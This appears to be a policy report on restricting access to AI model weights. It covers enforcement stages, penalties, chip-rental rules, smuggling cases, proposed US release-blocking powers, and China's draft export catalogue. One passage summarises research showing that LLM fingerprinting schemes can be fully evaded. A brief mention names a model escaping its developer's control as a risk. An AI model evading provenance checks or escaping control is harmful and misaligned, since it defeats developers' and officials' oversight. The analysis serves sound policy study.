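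A licence to hold weights abroad most resembles authorisation for federal use, because a company accepts security conditions in return for something it wants. Those conditions don't apply to a developer that keeps its weights in the United States and lets only Americans handle them, since nothing it does counts as an export. A foreign partner could therefore face stricter security rules than the American company that made the model, even though both hold the same weights and the American company is the more obvious target.

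## How a restriction is enforced

Good security makes a breach less likely, but some holders will break the rules on purpose and some thieves will succeed. Suppose that an American developer delivers the weights of a closed model to a data analysis company in Malaysia, which promises to keep them on its own servers. A Chinese defence firm on the Entity List then pays the company $50 million for a copy. If the firm's listing covers everything subject to the EAR, as many do, sending it the weights without a licence is an illegal reexport. Officials and companies have a chance to prevent the transfer, or respond to it, at eight stages:

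| Stage | Who acts | With what power | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the model exists | Developer, government testers | Mostly voluntary disclosure | Announcements, tests, training records |
| Licensing | Exporter, BIS | Refusal, or conditions on the sale | The application and the contract |
| Checking the recipient | Exporter, BIS officers abroad | Refusal; a request to visit the site | Ownership records, inspections |
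| Recording copies | Developer, recipient | Contract terms, record-keeping rules | Access logs, lists of sites |
| Detecting the breach | Developer, employees, websites, spies | Monitoring, rewards for tips | Unusual traffic, a tip, a file online |
| Attributing it | Investigators, developer's engineers | Subpoenas and search warrants | Payments, messages, marks in the model |
| Punishing it | BIS, Justice Department, courts | Fines, prison, export bans | Proof that satisfies a court |
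| Limiting the damage | Websites, cloud companies, BIS | Removing files, closing accounts, restricting chips | Matching files, customer records |

### Before the transfer

No general federal law requires a developer to tell BIS that it has trained a powerful model. Officials mostly learn of one from the developer, through an announcement or the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. A 2025 Senate bill would have made disclosure compulsory. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including the weights, or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*. Officials could then have examined the model directly, but the department would also have held another copy that could be stolen.

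Under the January 2025 control issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the developer in the example would have had to apply for a licence to deliver the weights to Malaysia, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. BIS removed its entry for weights in November 2026, so the developer would now normally need no licence unless it knew of a prohibited user or purpose or had received an is-informed letter. Without a licence requirement, BIS would have no application to refuse and no record of who received the file.

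The exporter makes the first check on the recipient. BIS can then carry out an end-use check, in which an officer visits the site to see whether the item is there and how the recipient is using it. The visit proves little about weights, because the Malaysian company could sell a copy and still have its own to show the officer.

A register of copies would list every site that holds the weights, who operates each site and who has access. It could not reveal secret copies, but it would help investigators trace a leak. If a model had six registered holders, they would have six places to look. If the Malaysian company also had to certify each quarter that it had made no other copies, officials could prosecute it for a false certificate even if they could not prove when the file left.

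Auditors can test whether a holder's security works, compare its logs with the register and look for large transfers of data. An annual visit is a poor way to catch a copy that takes 20 minutes to make, especially if the person who made it can edit the logs. Sending the logs to an independent party as they are written would prevent such editing.

### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. The bureau has had roughly 500 to 600 staff in recent years to handle licences and investigations for all controlled civilian technology. About a dozen of its officers are posted abroad. In 2024 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia, where much of the recent chip smuggling passed through.

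Prosecutors put the value of the chips in four recent smuggling cases at about $974 million, roughly four times BIS's 2026 budget. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also contrasts the scale of the trade with BIS's resources. The budget matters less for weights in one respect, because only a handful of companies make frontier models and a small team at BIS could watch them closely. But that team would need people who understand how developers store and serve models, and the same companies can pay them far more than the government does.

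### Detecting a breach

The developer is well placed to notice a theft from its own servers, but much less likely to notice a copy made by a customer in Malaysia. Unless the buyer posts the file online, the best evidence is likely to come from a person who knows about the deal.

Rewards can make such people more likely to come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their tips on export violations. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people know about the sale of the weights, and that each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. If a reward raised each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 40 per cent. A small circle of loyal officers in an intelligence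 service would hardly respond to a reward, but employees of an ordinary company might, particularly if the law also protected them from dismissal.

Websites that host models can search for a leaked file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash, so the check is fast and almost never wrong. But changing even one weight changes the hash, and compressing or fine-tuning a model changes many weights. Requiring websites to check hashes would catch careless reposting of the original file, but they would need to test the model itself to find altered versions.

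### Marks and fingerprints

Engineers can check whether a suspect model derives from the original by comparing the weights of the two. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models came from separate training runs. The tests correctly identified every related pair among all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. A second version still worked when someone had rearranged the weights to hide their origin or had retrained individual layers from scratch.

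This is strong evidence if investigators have the suspect's weights, as they would after a leak on a public website. If the Chinese defence firm keeps the model on a private network, investigators have nothing to compare. If the firm offers the model to customers through an API, investigators can see only the model's answers.

A developer can insert fingerprints into a model before handing over the weights. It trains the model to give a particular unlikely answer to each of several secret prompts, and later tries those prompts on a suspect model to check whether it came from those weights. Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 such pairs into a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse. Many of the fingerprints survived further fine-tuning. Having so many is useful because each test reveals some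 of them to whoever runs the suspect model.

A determined thief can defeat many of these fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and completely evaded identification in all of them while keeping the models useful, for example by suppressing answers that looked memorised. Earlier tests had mostly examined ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to catch a company that carelessly reuses a stolen model than an intelligence service that expects them.

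Both methods identify the model but not the person who leaked it. To identify the leaker, the developer has to mark each recipient's copy differently and record who received which copy. Two recipients who compare their files could find the differences and remove or blend them. A mark traced to the Malaysian company's copy wouldn't prove that the company sold it, because a hacker might have stolen it. Investigators would still need to find the payment or the messages.

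Wide searches also produce false matches. A test that wrongly linked one unrelated model in 1,000 to the original would flag about 2,000 unrelated models on a website with two million. Flagged models should be tested more closely before they are removed, because automatic removal would take down a lot of legitimate work.

### Penalties

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. The dollar figure is the current one in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. BIS can also take away a violator's right to export or to receive exports. For a wilful violation, the Act's maximum criminal penalty is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

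The civil penalty figure dates from 2025. Agencies normally raise such amounts each year with inflation, but the 2025 government shutdown prevented officials from producing that October's price data, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* confirms that agencies kept using the 2025 amounts.

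In the example, twice the value of the sale is $100 million. BIS sometimes goes to that limit. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its shipments to a Chinese chipmaker. The rule works less well for weights that someone gives away, because there is no price to double. A court might estimate what the model was worth. If it used the fixed sum instead, the fine would be less than the roughly $470,000 it costs to rent chips to run one copy of Kimi K3 for a year.

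### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will break the rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. If *G* is its gain, *p* the chance of punishment and *F* the penalty, the rule deters it only if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. For a breach worth $50 million with a 5 per cent chance of detection, assuming that detection always leads to punishment:

- 0.05 × *F* > $50 million
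- *F* > $50 million ÷ 0.05
- *F* > $1 billion

In this example, the expected cost of the $100 million maximum civil penalty is only $5 million. If the court also confiscated the $50 million gain, the violator would keep it only by escaping punishment, but the additional penalty would still have to exceed $950 million to deter the violation.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter a $50 million breach |
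|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 25% | $200 million |
| 50% | $100 million |

The maximum fine for a single violation is twice the transaction's value, which is enough to deter a violation only if the chance of punishment is above 50 per cent. That is optimistic for weights. The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection, because investigators must also identify the culprit and win the case. If they detect half of all breaches, attribute 40 per cent of those and punish a quarter of the culprits they identify, the chance of punishment is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 5 per cent.

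Improving any of those three rates reduces the penalty needed, and is often more realistic than imposing a larger fine. If the whistleblower reward raised the chance of punishment to 40 per cent, a penalty of about $125 million would be enough. A billion-dollar fine would also do little to deter a front company with $2 million in the bank.

The calculation leaves out some penalties that can matter more than fines. The prospect of 20 years in prison may deter an executive who would risk the shareholders' money. Prosecutors can charge several violations over one scheme, which raises the total possible penalty. For a company that depends on American suppliers, an export ban can be worse than fines or prison sentences. When the Commerce Department banned American exports to the Chinese equipment maker ZTE in 2018, the company stopped its main operations within weeks, and it later paid $1 billion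 to have the ban lifted.

### States and people nobody can identify

None of this does much to deter the Chinese defence firm itself. An American court cannot make the firm's managers appear, and American prosecutors have charged many foreign government hackers who have never stood trial. The firm may own nothing in the United States, BIS has already put it on the Entity List, and its government may reward it for getting the model. A state also values a frontier model for uses such as intelligence work or military planning, which no fine is designed to offset.

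Even a severe penalty does little to deter someone who posts weights anonymously on a forum and is confident that nobody will identify them.

The Malaysian company is easier to penalize because it has a bank, directors who travel, and American suppliers that can stop serving it. Penalties work best on intermediaries like this one. If intermediaries fear being caught, a state that wants the weights may have to pay them more. A state that breaks into the developer's servers needs no intermediary, so protection then depends on how well the developer secures the weights.

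### Limiting the damage

After a leak, the developer can ask websites to remove the file, although this doesn't work against a state that keeps its copy secret. The developer can also warn the people most at risk. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find and fix them before an attacker does. This defence only works if the developer discovers the theft early, and it would help less against a biological attack.

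The developer should also tell the government what the model can do without its safeguards. Otherwise, officials may spend their first days testing for capabilities the developer already knows about.

### Computing power as a second line

A model is useless to someone who cannot run it, so governments can try to keep chips from high-risk parties even after weights have been stolen. The same measures apply to weights that anyone can download. Restricting chips does little against a small group, which can rent the 32 H200 chips that Kimi K3 needs, but does more against a state that wants to run thousands of copies or train the next model.

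American controls on chips had a gap that suited large customers. A Chinese company could not freely import advanced chips, but it could rent them from a data centre in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to opinions from 2009 and 2014 in which the Bureau of Industry and Security treated providing computing power as something other than an export. In May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A Malaysian data centre that bought chips for itself and rented them to such a company did not clearly fall under that requirement.

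### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November addresses these rentals by requiring an exporter to have a licence if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that fail the headquarters test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

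The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

- TPP of one H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760
- copies of Kimi K3 that they could run: 760 ÷ 32 ≈ 23

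Training is much harder to fit under the threshold. If the chips worked at 40 per cent of their top speed, a common rate for large training runs, 760 of them would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore does more to prevent a Chinese developer from training a frontier model on rented chips than to prevent a hostile party from running a stolen one. This matches its stated purpose. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage about keeping companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.)

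Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. Data centres that share resources as a unified whole count as one, so an operator cannot split a customer's work between two linked buildings to stay below the threshold. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made machines, and chips that a data centre bought for one purpose and later transfers or puts to a prohibited use. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A customer could still stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected companies, and perhaps only the customer would know the total.

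The duty depends on what the exporter knows. Data centres and exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, a check that also failed in the smuggling cases. The licence requirement appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because buying them for a data centre in Virginia, for example, is not an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule "materially narrows" the bureau's old position on cloud services but does not entirely reverse it.

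However, BIS has allowed some chip sales to China. Under a policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026, it reviews case by case any application to export chips about as powerful as the H200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Every chip sold this way weakens the second line against the Chinese state, even if the buyer follows the conditions.

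### What chip smuggling shows

Smugglers have moved chips in large numbers, even though chips are heavy, expensive and traceable by serial number, and so should be much easier to control than weights. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes cases that prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Eleven people face charges, and two have pleaded guilty. The method was similar each time. A front company (one was a property company in Tampa, Florida) bought the hardware from a legitimate American supplier, the paperwork named a buyer that never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the shipment on to China.

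At roughly $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $974 million buys about 24,000 chips. If all of them had reached one site and run at the same 40 per cent of top speed, they could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about four months. This is an upper estimate of what one party could have gained, because the chips probably went to several buyers and the cases involve various models of chip.

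Prosecuted cases give little indication of how much smuggling prosecutors miss. The total trade is worth nearly $10 billion if they catch 10 per cent of it by value, or about $2 billion if they catch half.

An investigation can also take years. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement about it with Commerce. Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that the contract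 records do not show the hardware reached China.

An investigation that slow can still be useful when the restricted goods are chips. Nvidia could cut off a suspect buyer before anyone had proved a crime, and officials can seize hardware that is still in transit or in storage. Physical goods also leave evidence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Two years after someone copied a model's weights, however, investigators might have no logs left to examine, and downloadable models would probably have surpassed the stolen one.

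Smuggling is also expensive and slow for the buyer, and the maker may refuse to repair smuggled machines. These problems burden a company trying to equip a large data centre. They matter little to a small group that needs 32 chips for a few weeks, because renting chips under a false name is cheaper and easier than smuggling them.

### Powers to block a model

In 2026 Anthropic and members of Congress proposed giving officials new powers over the release of models, so that they could act before a dangerous model left its developer. The proposals differ most in who must make the case for or against a release, and to whom.

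| Proposal | When a model can be stopped | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | When officials judge it unsafe; negotiators had not settled the details | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | When it poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Whenever its developer lacks federal permission | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

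A draft Senate bill would let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could then go to federal court. Developers would also have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that relied mainly on congressional aides because nobody had published the bill's text.

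Enforcing the restriction before a court rules suits model weights, because a developer that wins can still publish them, while a ruling after publication comes too late to prevent their transfer.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained in October, requires the government to go to court first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) puts the threshold at an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the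 results.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Evaluators would certify themselves, so developers could choose the cheapest and least demanding. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The draft requires the court to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm that might follow if it issues no order. Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

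The word "imminent" is a particular problem for weights. If a group could use a published model to develop a pathogen over eight months, a judge might reasonably find that no attack was imminent on the day of release, even though an order after that day could not keep the weights from the group. A better test would be whether the release would make serious harm substantially more likely at any time while the model was useful.

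Anthropic had a fair reason to want a court involved, because it had received a sudden, unexplained order that June. Its draft is closer than the Senate's to the procedure the Supreme Court required for film censors, which would help the draft survive a free-speech challenge. A judge could protect both interests by putting the release on hold and deciding the case quickly. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

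Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal in September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new department had staff and rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced systems. If officials did nothing, a model would stay unreleased, whereas the other two proposals would allow its release.

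The department would also know more than BIS does about which models exist. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that it would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology developed. Inspectors with that access could keep a register of model copies and check it against the servers.

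*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) proposes up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the Export Control Reform Act. Its larger changes are ten-year bans from working in the industry and the "corporate death penalty". These could deter a developer that would treat a fine as a business expense. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won a majority in November, but Wilkins was unsure whether moderate Democrats would support it, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

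None of these powers would bind a developer in Beijing or Paris. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from developing superintelligence.

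## Restrictions by more than one country

If the United States keeps a closed model's weights from a hostile party and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model, the party can download the Chinese one. American companies then lose some customers because of the restriction, and the party still gets an equally capable model. A Chinese restriction would fail in the same way if an American company published a model as capable as the restricted one. At the end of 2026, these two countries supply nearly all the strongest models, so how well each one's restrictions work depends heavily on what the other does.

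### A choice between two suppliers

Suppose that each country has a developer with an equally dangerous model, and each government decides whether to let its developer publish the weights.

- **Both restrain:** dangerous parties get neither model, and neither country loses users to the other.
- **One restrains alone:** dangerous parties use the other country's model. The country that held back suffers the same harm as if it had published, and also loses foreign users and influence to its rival.
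- **Both publish:** they compete for the same users. The harm is about the same as if one had published, because a second equal model adds little.

Suppose, for illustration, that any publication harms each country by 6. If only one country publishes, it gains 4 in users and influence and the other loses 2. If both publish, neither gains an advantage over the other.

| | China restrains | China publishes |
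|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0 each | US −8, China −2 |
| **US publishes** | US −2, China −8 | −6 each |

Each country does best by matching the other. If the United States expects China to show restraint, restraint is worth 0 and publishing −2. If it expects China to publish, restraint is worth −8 and publishing −6. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. If the harm were 10, a 25 per cent likelihood would be enough.

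If the harm were only 3, publishing alone would be worth 1, and each country would do better to publish whatever the other did. Both would then end up at −3, when they could have had 0 if neither published. Trust would not solve that problem, because an agreement would also need a penalty for breaking it. The two governments' estimates of the harm therefore matter as much as their trust in each other.

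Chinese companies have gained users and influence by releasing open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. An article in Lawfare compares free weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone networks.

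Restraint would be harder on China than on the United States, though. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, so an American ban on publishing would affect them little. Chinese companies rely more on publication to reach foreign customers. A product director at Zhipu (Z.ai) told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese. China also could not solve the problem by itself, because if its developers stopped publishing, a high-risk party could still download a slightly weaker American model, Amazon's Ergo.

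Restraint is harder to sustain when there are more suppliers. If four countries could each supply an equally capable model, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of withholding it, the chance of all four doing so would be about 66 per cent (0.9⁴).

### Beijing's consultations in mid-2026

Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. Reuters reported on 7 July that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

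The restrictions under discussion could have covered both open and closed models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also raised the possibility of making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, and of limiting funding for AI start-ups. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

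A scheme with three tiers, which commentators often mention alongside these talks, came from a scholar. Cheung and Wang trace it to Chen Bing of Nankai University, who presented it in May at a discussion organised by the Supreme People's Court:

- **Basic technology:** developers file a notice with regulators and may publish.
- **Frontier technology:** developers face export controls and a security assessment.
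- **Core technology that affects national security:** developers in principle may not publish it, or may do so only within a tightly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody would be allowed to publish, such as those that could help someone figure out how to make a chemical or biological weapon. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience, but the government had not adopted tiers.

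### The draft catalogue of 16 October

China controls technology exports through a catalogue with two lists. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation of the previous version, explains that technologies on the prohibited list may never leave China, while those on the restricted list go through a review. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, the restricted list has included AI since August 2020. China added software for personalised recommendations three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

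On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. The prohibited AI entries include technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists two others: large models trained on the country's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to the state, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

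The restricted entries matter more for ordinary developers. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that these entries cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, and names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as above the size threshold. The restricted list also includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

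Officials can check a model's parameter count more easily than its training compute, because anyone with the file can count the weights. But a developer can easily avoid the threshold by building a model just below it, with 1.9 trillion parameters. Like a compute threshold, a parameter threshold will also become outdated as better training methods make smaller models more capable. The capability test could cover those smaller models if officials had a reliable way to measure the models' capabilities.

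The scope of the ban on malicious-code technology is unclear. The entry could be read as prohibiting the export of any general-purpose model that can write exploits, such as Zhipu's newest, or only of specialised hacking tools.

### Weights and hosted services in the ministry's text

The announcement does not mention weights. Its main text, as reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), refers to technologies for large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and leaves the detailed entries to an annex.

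The control would still apply to weights because of how the ministry defines an export. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a spokesperson says that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model locally abroad counts as an export, and installing a model requires its weights. A Chinese company can get an automatic licence if it installs the model in its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

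The ministry does not count hosted access as an export of the model, whether through an API, a website, an app or a subscription service. Lutnick took the opposite position in June towards Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, even though a phone running one holds a copy of its weights. These versions are normally less capable than the full model, but the spokesperson set no limit on their size or abilities.

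### Registration before export

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology in the draft. The duty covers transfers of ownership to a foreign party, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and cases in which the owner or controller of the technology becomes foreign. It also applies to exports that were already under way. The company has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the technology, its destination, its intended use and the expected price. These requirements suit a contract with one customer better than an upload to a public website, where anyone can download the technology.

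According to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry wants the information so that it can learn what companies need to export and prevent potential risks.

AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the first known cases as state approval. But Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), citing the CCTV-linked account, reports only that the two developers had completed registration and then published models and licensed them abroad. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes the same account as saying that companies could continue to sell their products "as usual". All of these reports rely on a source close to the government, but Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November also suggests that registration had not stopped open releases.

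The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries appear not to have issued a final catalogue by early December, and the registration duty lasts until one takes effect.

### How the Chinese draft compares with the American control

| | American control, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ training operations, closed models only | 2 trillion parameters, or leading capabilities |
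| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishing new weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence, with a presumption of denial for most countries | Licence, automatic for a Chinese company's own cloud |
| Hosted access | Not covered | Not covered |
| Favoured recipients | 18 partner countries | Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |

The last row refers to a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries founded in July 2026. The Chinese ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among the body's members.

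The American control let a developer publish weights without telling BIS. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that China would exempt models already published but give future open releases automatic licences. The ministry says a company could export almost as soon as it had filed. Even so, officials would learn of a release in advance and could later make the licence harder to get.

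Because both rules exempt published weights, neither would have kept Kimi K3 from a criminal group.

### Whether Beijing is closing its open models

CNAS argued in July that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the frontier. It also warned that if officials draw a line badly, an open model that passes it will spread worldwide. After the October draft, CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the controls "signaled a potential shift" away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

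Cheung and Wang, writing in August for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, expected tiered restrictions, with basic models remaining open and the most sensitive ones staying in China. They thought Beijing had strong reasons not to close every model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of American computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. It also allows Chinese banks, government agencies and the armed forces to run models offline, without depending on a company that could cut them off.

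Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers it undecided whether China will restrict open-weight models. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster expects officials to stop an open release only when its security risks outweigh the benefits to China and cannot be reduced in another way. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the authorities already monitor China's internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen is more likely to change officials' minds. Chinese models trail American ones, so officials may expect the Americans to encounter new dangers first.

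The October draft supports Cheung and Wang's prediction about tiers. In the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an industry researcher describes "core" large models as prohibited and "important" ones as restricted. But automatic licences for open releases fit Webster's view better than Chilukuri's. Beijing has created a way to stop a release but has not shown that it intends to use it.

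Events since August also suggest that a model's abilities alone will not lead to a ban. Webster asked whether officials would accept the open release of a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Zhipu's newest open model has since roughly matched Mythos at building exploits, and Chinese companies have kept publishing their models. Webster points out that an attacker also needs skill and computing power. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people could run the largest models on a scale that threatens China. But the difficulty of running models at that scale would not stop a criminal group that needs only one copy.

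Companies may also withhold model weights for their own reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba released the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API before publishing weights again with Qwen 3.8. A foreign business that depends on Chinese releases could therefore lose them even without a government order.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. PBS News describes the channel as being for incidents that could threaten national security. Neither report mentions a commitment to restrict access to model weights.

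Keeping models from non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, is nevertheless the most promising subject for an agreement. The Chinese ministry said one reason for its draft was the danger of such groups obtaining malicious-code technology. It also said China wanted to work with other countries against the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. BIS expressed a similar fear about terrorists in January 2025. Each government may want strong models for its own armed forces, but neither benefits if an extortion gang obtains one.

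The incident channel could already help in a limited way. If someone stole a closed model's weights in California, American officials could warn China about what the model can do, and Chinese officials could ask local websites to remove copies. Preventing transfers is harder. The two governments could agree to screen customers for closed weights, but to keep open weights from criminals and terrorists, they would also have to limit what honest developers may publish.

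### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use items, which are civilian goods and technology with military uses. Its 42 members agree on common lists, and each applies them through its own law. The United States, Russia, Japan and most EU countries belong, but China does not.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be a poor forum for an agreement on weights. Members decide by consensus, so Russia could block a new entry, and the main Chinese developers would remain outside it. Its control lists also exempt technology and software in the public domain. Members can coordinate without a formal decision, as several did in 2024 when they adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. The same method could align rules on closed weights among the United States,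 Britain, France and Japan, but could not replace an agreement with China.

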